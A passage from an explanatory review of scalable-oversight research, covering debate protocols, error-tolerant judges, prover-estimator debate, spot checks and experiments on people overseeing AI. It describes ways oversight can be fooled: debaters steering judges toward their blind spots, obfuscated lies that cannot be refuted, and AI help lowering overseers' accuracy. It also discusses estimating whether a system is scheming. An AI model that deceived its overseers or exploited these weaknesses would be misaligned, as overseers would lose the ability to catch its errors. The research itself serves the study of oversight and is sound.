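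Correlated errors limit the gain from summing judgments, but they make a chain of judgments more reliable. The chain would be right 95 percent of the time if the mistakes in the ten steps always occurred together, but only 50 percent of the time if no two ever did.

Iterated amplification can split a question into parts to be weighed together or into steps that depend on each other. Weighing the cost of a transit design against its usefulness is like adding up cues. But one of the toy problems was to apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times. The system did this by working out the result of about half the repetitions and using it twice. Answers at each level were slightly less accurate than those one level down, because each depended on several of them being right. If a 99 percent reliable step were used 32 times with independent errors, the result would be right about 72 percent of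 the time.

Even a sum can be as fragile as a chain of steps if only the exact total counts as correct. In another toy problem, the system had to add up a function's values, and one wrong value would usually make the answer wrong.

In recursive reward modelling, a person forms an overall rating after seeing several separate assessments, much as an interviewer does. The hiring studies suggest that adding up the assessments by rule would often be more accurate. But each successive AI system learns from ratings that the previous one helped to produce.

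Debate is designed as a chain, so a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the rest is good. Irving and colleagues chose this rule because it lets a short debate stand in for a huge tree of possible arguments. They recognised that the rule is awkward for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggested having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

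### Repeating and checking the steps

Having several judges vote on each step can make a chain of judgments more reliable. If three independent judges are each right 95 percent of the time, their majority is right 99.3 percent of the time, and the ten-step chain is right 93 percent of the time. With five judges, the chain's accuracy rises to 99 percent. But if 2 percent of steps mislead every judge, adding judges cannot raise the chain's accuracy above 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent.

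A separate checker can also help. If the checker catches four out of five errors and raises no false alarms, each step becomes 99 percent reliable and the whole chain 90 percent.

In debate, an opponent checks the argument. If the opponent can find any false step, the person judging has to assess only that step, so a ten-step argument could be judged as reliably as a single step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of s simple operations can work out the answer to a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion operations, the limit is about 33 bits.

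However, Bob also chooses the step when Alice is right. Suppose her argument has ten true steps, the judge has a 5 percent chance of getting each one wrong, and Bob has learned which ones the judge would get wrong. The judge then accepts Alice's correct argument only if they would be right about all ten steps, which brings the figure back down to 60 percent.

### A judge who is wrong on some questions

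The theory in the original debate paper treats judges as "limited but free of error". Geoffrey Irving has since proposed a weaker assumption, that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

The rules of Irving's protocol allow for mistakes in the person's answers. One debater, Bob, can change the answers to a set of questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total, and the other, Alice, has to win anyway. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that holds even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A ten-step chain of reasoning fails if Bob's set includes any one of its steps. If 66 of 99 studies support a claim and a simple majority is enough, Bob would have to overturn 17 of the 66 to defeat it.

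Bob's set would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask the copy whether each question that comes up belongs to the set. The organisers reset the copy after every answer and test it on a random sample of questions to make sure it does not overrule the person too often. It is unclear how well this works for debaters with limited computing power.

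It is harder to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. Suppose they are wrong on 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet. Training rewards debaters for winning, so they may learn to steer debates towards that 1 percent. If half the questions that reach the person come from it, the person will be wrong half the time. Counting every question anyone could ask doesn't solve the problem, because questions about any particular program are such a small share of the total that Bob could overrule all of them and barely change the error rate.

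Developers can at least record which questions trained debaters bring to the person, and have a larger team spend more time on a sample of them to estimate how often the person is wrong. This works only if the larger team does not share the person's mistakes. If it does, developers could raise ε until the AI systems stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but the safety margin would then depend on how high ε can go before the systems stop being useful rather than on how often people are wrong.

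### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also fails if Bob knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time.

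Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If one claim in ten is false at each of six levels, and Bob guesses every time, he has a one in a million chance of ending at a false claim. Alice can therefore lie easily, while Bob would need an impossible computation to prove that she lied. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

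### What prover-estimator debate proves

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. Bob's new probabilities for its parts should agree with his earlier probability for the whole. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other. In the last round, a person's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

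In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she cannot pick a range on which Bob is badly wrong, and she earns almost nothing by lying.

The main theorem depends on a property called stability. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated. For a chain of ten steps, ρ is 10, so a 5 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion wrong up to 50 percent of the time. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the studies are in favour, ρ is only about 4, even with thousands of studies.

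With d levels of splitting, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob that keeps Alice's average reward to at most Alice's share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount that shrinks as Bob computes more.

An Alice that often lies can therefore earn less than an honest one, and Bob does not need vastly more computing power to ensure this.

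The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to know the correct answer to every subclaim. Stability matters only for this guarantee. Bob can defeat a correct argument if it is unstable, so the protocol fails by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Both parts treat the person's answers in the last round as correct. If people tended to disbelieve claims that sound negative, for example, Alice could word the subclaims to exploit this.

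The result holds only on average over many questions. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find a Bob that does as well. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the theorem to fix an error in the original definition of stability.

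*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) shows that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent, and intelligence analysts often do not. Barnes, commenting on the post, was impressed by the mathematics but doubted that it changes much about obfuscated arguments. For Barnes, the problem had always been to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones when both are large and delicate, and this protocol rejects both.

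### Spot checks on stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for stable arguments. Alice answers every subclaim. Bob wins at once if he shows that the conclusion depends too much on a few of them. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to examine further. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies support a claim, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the studies she lists as supporting it do not, so a random pick from that list has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error.

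With 99 subclaims per split and three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgments. If ρ is 4, each run of the protocol needs one judgment and has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 290 runs would catch it with 99 percent probability. This guarantee holds for every question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that relies only on people's judgments, with no information about how they form them, needs a number of judgments that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d.

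*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, since two equally capable AI systems, one of them honest, may not be available. Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers used to reach it were wrong. If that fraction is 1 percent, a system that reports a false result must have misreported more than 1 percent of the answers. Checking 300 answers at random would then find a misreported one with at least 95 percent probability, however many answers there are in total. The full protocol also has to verify that the system asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

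Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This corrects random slips, but not a mistake that most people make however the question is worded. They also cite a proof that there is no general way to check a result with little work when it depends on every answer being right.

Human error is a serious problem for such spot checks. Suppose the person in Li and colleagues' protocol is wrong 5 percent of the time. An honest Alice would then lose 5 percent of runs, while a dishonest Alice with a 1 in 64 chance of exposure would lose about 6.4 percent. An overseer would need thousands of runs and a precise estimate of the person's error rate to tell them apart.

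### The problem of combining correlated evidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that existing schemes may not work for one of the tasks that developers most want to automate, which is research on whether the next AI system is safe. The goal of this research is an overall estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. Their argument runs as follows:

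1. Developers need an estimate that is well calibrated and also shows that the risk is low.
2. Producing one involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically flawed. Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to interpret indirect tests, such as tests of honesty. They also have to combine many findings that could be wrong for the same reasons.
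3. The research will therefore contain errors that nobody notices. These may be harder to spot than errors in human research, because training for approval favours the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes, share training data, use arguments that people may be unable to follow, and write more than people can read.
4. Most sciences correct such errors over time, but here an error might come to light only after developers have released a dangerous system.
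5. AI systems therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval is not enough. Developers can train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or they can use an oversight scheme.

Bowkis and colleagues then give two reasons why the oversight schemes might fail. One is that some parts will still require judgment. For instance, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and experts may disagree. They accept that splitting a judgment is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But the parts aren't always easier, as the Pennsylvania parole interviewers' four ratings showed.

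The other reason is that the schemes have no good way to recombine correlated probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. For illustration, suppose there is a 50 percent prior chance that the system is scheming, and each paper has an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result if the system is not scheming and a 40 percent chance if it is. Ten reassuring papers would lower the probability of scheming to 0.1 percent if they were independent.

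Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case each paper has an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The ten papers then lower the probability of scheming only to about 9 percent. More papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it further.

If ten papers rely on the same mistaken theory, a debate in which the judge checks each paper separately could miss the mistake, because all ten might otherwise be sound. Having an AI system pick out a few key papers would help, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that several papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing the papers in pairs is not enough.

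### Replies and later work

The objection about recombining is stronger against the schemes of 2018 than against prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a joint probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims, so he can express the belief that ten papers will either all hold up or all fail. The definition of stability already allows for any correlation. But the work grows so fast with the number of subclaims that ten papers would be too many for one split. The protocol also needs an agreed rule that gives the right conclusion once the correct answers to the subclaims are known. Nobody has such a rule for turning many indirect tests into a probability of scheming.

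Another possible reply is that people will be less overconfident than Bowkis and colleagues fear. If people know that some AI-written research is wrong, they can give all of it less weight. Progress would then be slower, since thousands of papers might change their minds no more than a few good ones would. This is reasonable when people don't know where the errors are, but they can properly discount a shared assumption only if they suspect it exists.

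Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating chains of reasoning differently from sums of evidence. AI systems could write mathematical arguments as proofs that a computer can check, which removes human error from the steps, and debate could handle claims that rest on many uncertain observations. They hope that most important questions fall into one of these groups. A safety assessment may fit neither, because it can rest on a great deal of evidence and still depend on one assumption.

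Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, to see whether they combine the probabilities correctly. They also suggest having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture most of what it found. Reviewers would have fewer correlations to account for, and developers could score the new studies by how well another AI system predicts the original findings from them.

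Other researchers want to improve the human judgments themselves. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining alternatives and lack of expertise as the main obstacles to human supervision. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the same institute, UK AISI, asks whether training works better if developers give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' answers or let raters discuss a response before they judge it. Discussion helped in the experiment with the Roman emperors, but raters of advanced AI systems may all find the same bad argument convincing.

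The agenda also calls for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for experiments that slightly change the participants' answers to see how much the final result changes. These experiments would show whether real arguments are as stable as the theorems require.

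## Experiments with human overseers

The guarantees for debate and similar schemes depend on how often people judge the pieces of the work correctly, which only experiments can measure. Experiments can also show whether people who split the work, or who get help from an AI system, judge better than the system does alone.

### Early trials of splitting the work

Ought, a research non-profit, began testing the idea around 2018 without AI systems. It divided questions among people who each worked briefly and saw only a fragment of the problem. Whoever splits a question has to pass on all the context the next person needs.

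In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to books. A language model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book, but someone judging a summary of chapter 2 couldn't know that a minor detail would matter in chapter 30. A few of the final summaries were about as good as those written by people, but most were clearly worse, and many read like lists of events.

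Splitting a task works better when each part makes sense by itself. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), people repaired faulty programs that an AI model had written. When another model divided the programs into parts, non-experts fully repaired 63.3 percent of them, up from 30.0 percent, and experts fully repaired 90 percent, up from 56.7 percent. Test cases showed whether a repair worked. The repaired parts ran together as one program, so nobody had to combine separate judgments.

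### Deferring to the AI

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it wasn't. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, though the message counts are weak evidence for this because people may also send more messages about harder questions. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its users can.

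Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI model's own answer was right 75 percent of the time.

In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still significantly below the model's 75. The model got 192 of the questions wrong, and the participants got 72 of those right. But the percentages imply that they also got about 100 of the other 576 wrong, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

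Rejecting right answers is called under-reliance, and accepting wrong ones is called over-reliance. Suppose an AI system is right with probability a, and a person reviewing its answers is right with probability q₁ when the system is right and q₀ when it is wrong. The reviewer's accuracy is

a q₁ + (1 − a) q₀

which is higher than the system's accuracy only if

(1 − a) q₀ > a (1 − q₁)

If the system is right 75 percent of the time, a reviewer who rejects 10 percent of its right answers has to correct more than 30 percent of its wrong ones to improve on its accuracy. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer has to correct more than 90 percent. At 95 percent, even correcting every mistake would not make up for the right answers lost.

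Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They relied less on the model's answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy (73 percent) was not significantly higher than that of the other participants (69 percent).

In the second and main experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of six questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy: freelancers who received it were right 73 percent of the time and the others 74 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4 alone.

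Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39 percent of the suggested research questions would have helped a non-expert find GPT-4's mistakes.

### How often combinations beat the better of the two

These results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did .53 standard deviations better than people alone, but .35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

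The same team's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, had found that people and AI together outperformed people alone by .64 but fell short of the better of the two by .23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the result depended on who was more accurate. The combination beat the person alone by .46 when the person was more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by .54 when the AI was. Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with cases where the AI is more accurate.

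Part of the better one's lead can be luck, as with the best judge in a group, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall when the AI is clearly more accurate.

In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

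An AI system can decide most cases and leave the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority answer, and used the share of runs that gave that answer as the AI's confidence.

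The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual human raters and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of about five raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was .62 or lower, the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Letting the human majority decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the .62 cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences.

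Jain and colleagues also tested nine forms of help on the doubtful sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 69.3 percent of the time. Only one form clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3 percent. Raters given this help saw the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were no less accurate than raters without help.

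Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85 percent of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters a case for each verdict, as in a one-turn debate, made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the long texts.

In a follow-up, individual raters given the search results and quotations were right 75.1 percent of the time on the doubtful sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time. Voting added more than nine points, while the best form of help had added four. Using these votes raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3 percent.

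Part of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 percent probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1, and the search results and quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve.

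### The same methods on other tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, repeated the approach with more than 420 people without special expertise, on a wider range of tasks that included science questions, long texts and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time and the human majority 49.9 percent. Assigning questions by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

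People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split the questions it was least certain about into an average of nine parts each. People answered the parts the AI was unsure about, and the AI wrote a final answer from all the parts. Accuracy rose by 10 points on search questions and 25 points on questions about long texts, fell by 42 points on a set of difficult science questions, and did not change on the deception tasks. These figures are rough because they come from only 122 questions in eight sets. The researchers found that the method failed on deception because the AI had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the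 AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, started from a more promising position. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5 percent of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. They made different mistakes, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0 percent. The correlation between people's errors and AI models' errors was .41, compared with .60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model.

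Help from the AI removed much of this advantage. In one method, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Three answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
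| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Parts from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With either form of help, raters became more accurate on questions the AI got right, so the overall figures hid the loss. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help worked. On detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. The comparison between groups with and without help was not randomised, so other differences between them may explain part of these changes.

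Shi and colleagues then tried 260 setups for choosing between the human answer and the AI's. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each setup, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

One of these rules took the answer of whichever source was more confident. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same answer as averaging the two probabilities. If the AI gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and the people give it 30 percent, the average is 55 percent, so the answer is the AI's "yes". The rule can help only if the sources tend to be more confident when they are right. A right answer from Sonnet had a 73 percent chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50 percent for a useless measure. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64 percent.

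### Debates with human judges

Debate is meant to expose errors that people would otherwise miss. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. In the others, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random, a setup called consultancy. The AI systems could cite sources.

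Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy changed it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Judges with mainstream views gained about as much from debate as sceptics did. Their Brier score after debate was .231, better than the .335 after consultancy but only slightly better than the .25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time. When judges had the correct answer and the consultant argued against it, half of them gave it up. An ordinary AI assistant gives its best guess, so trusting it usually works much better than trusting a consultant. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than people who simply asked a leading model for its answer.

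*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 507 people and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The questions concerned little-known technologies, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it finished about nine points higher.

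Carro and colleagues also combined the judges' answers by majority vote. The vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3 percent of the time after debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not help; accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

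This trial compares debate with a plain vote by people who had no help. But the choice of participants kept the accuracy of that vote low, because voting cannot correct a false belief that half the group holds. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Asking an AI model directly would have been more accurate than any of these methods. Five commercial models answered the same kind of questions correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time without a debate. The trial therefore shows that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that people judging a debate can catch a more knowledgeable system's mistakes.

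### The comparison that is still missing

The table shows the closest comparison each trial offers between AI alone, people without help, and people with help or combined with AI.

| Trial | AI alone | People without help | With help or combined | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 75% | 55% (individuals) | 71% | Experts |
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% (vote) | 91.3% | Careful human raters |
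| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% (vote) | 69.3% | Existing answer keys |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% (vote) | 0.3 points below the better source, on average | Experts or checked answer keys |
| Rahman and colleagues | – | 63.2% (individuals) | 70.1% | Experts, from scientific articles |
| Carro and colleagues | 85–93% (other models) | 43.1% (vote) | 62.5% (vote) | The researchers |

Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can improve on an AI system that is more accurate than they are. But in their study, people helped only on cases where they were already better than the AI, and other human raters decided what counted as right.

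None of these trials had people score the parts of a piece of work and then combined the scores by a fixed rule, the method that worked best in hiring. In the trials by Xu and by Shi, an AI model combined the parts. The trials also gave unaided people less total time than assisted ones. If checking an answer with AI help takes 20 minutes, the fair comparison may be the average judgment of four unaided people who each spend five minutes on it.

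*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) treats writing a critique as about as much work as answering three questions, and compares critiques with a majority vote that takes similar effort.

A trial of the missing comparison would use questions with known answers on which the AI is more accurate than the raters. It would randomly assign raters to these conditions, with the same total working time in each:

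- People judge the whole answer without help, and the researchers average their judgments.
- People judge the whole answer with AI help, and the researchers average their judgments.
- People score the parts with AI help and then give an overall rating. The researchers average the overall ratings and, separately, add up the part scores with equal weights.

The first two conditions would show whether AI help improves accuracy more than additional people do. The third would show whether adding up the part scores is more accurate than using the raters' own overall ratings. The researchers would compare all the results with the accuracy of the AI alone, and report separately how often people caught its mistakes.

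Such a trial would need about 2,900 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy between two methods, assuming that exactly one of them is right on 15 percent of questions. Shi and colleagues had more questions than that, but most of the other trials had far fewer.

Data from Recchia and colleagues' main experiment could provide a first test. About 50 people in each group gave probabilities for the same 48 questions before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they saw it, and after their research. Averaging the probabilities from each stage would show whether the research added anything the group did not already know, and whether seeing the AI's answer led everyone to make the same errors.
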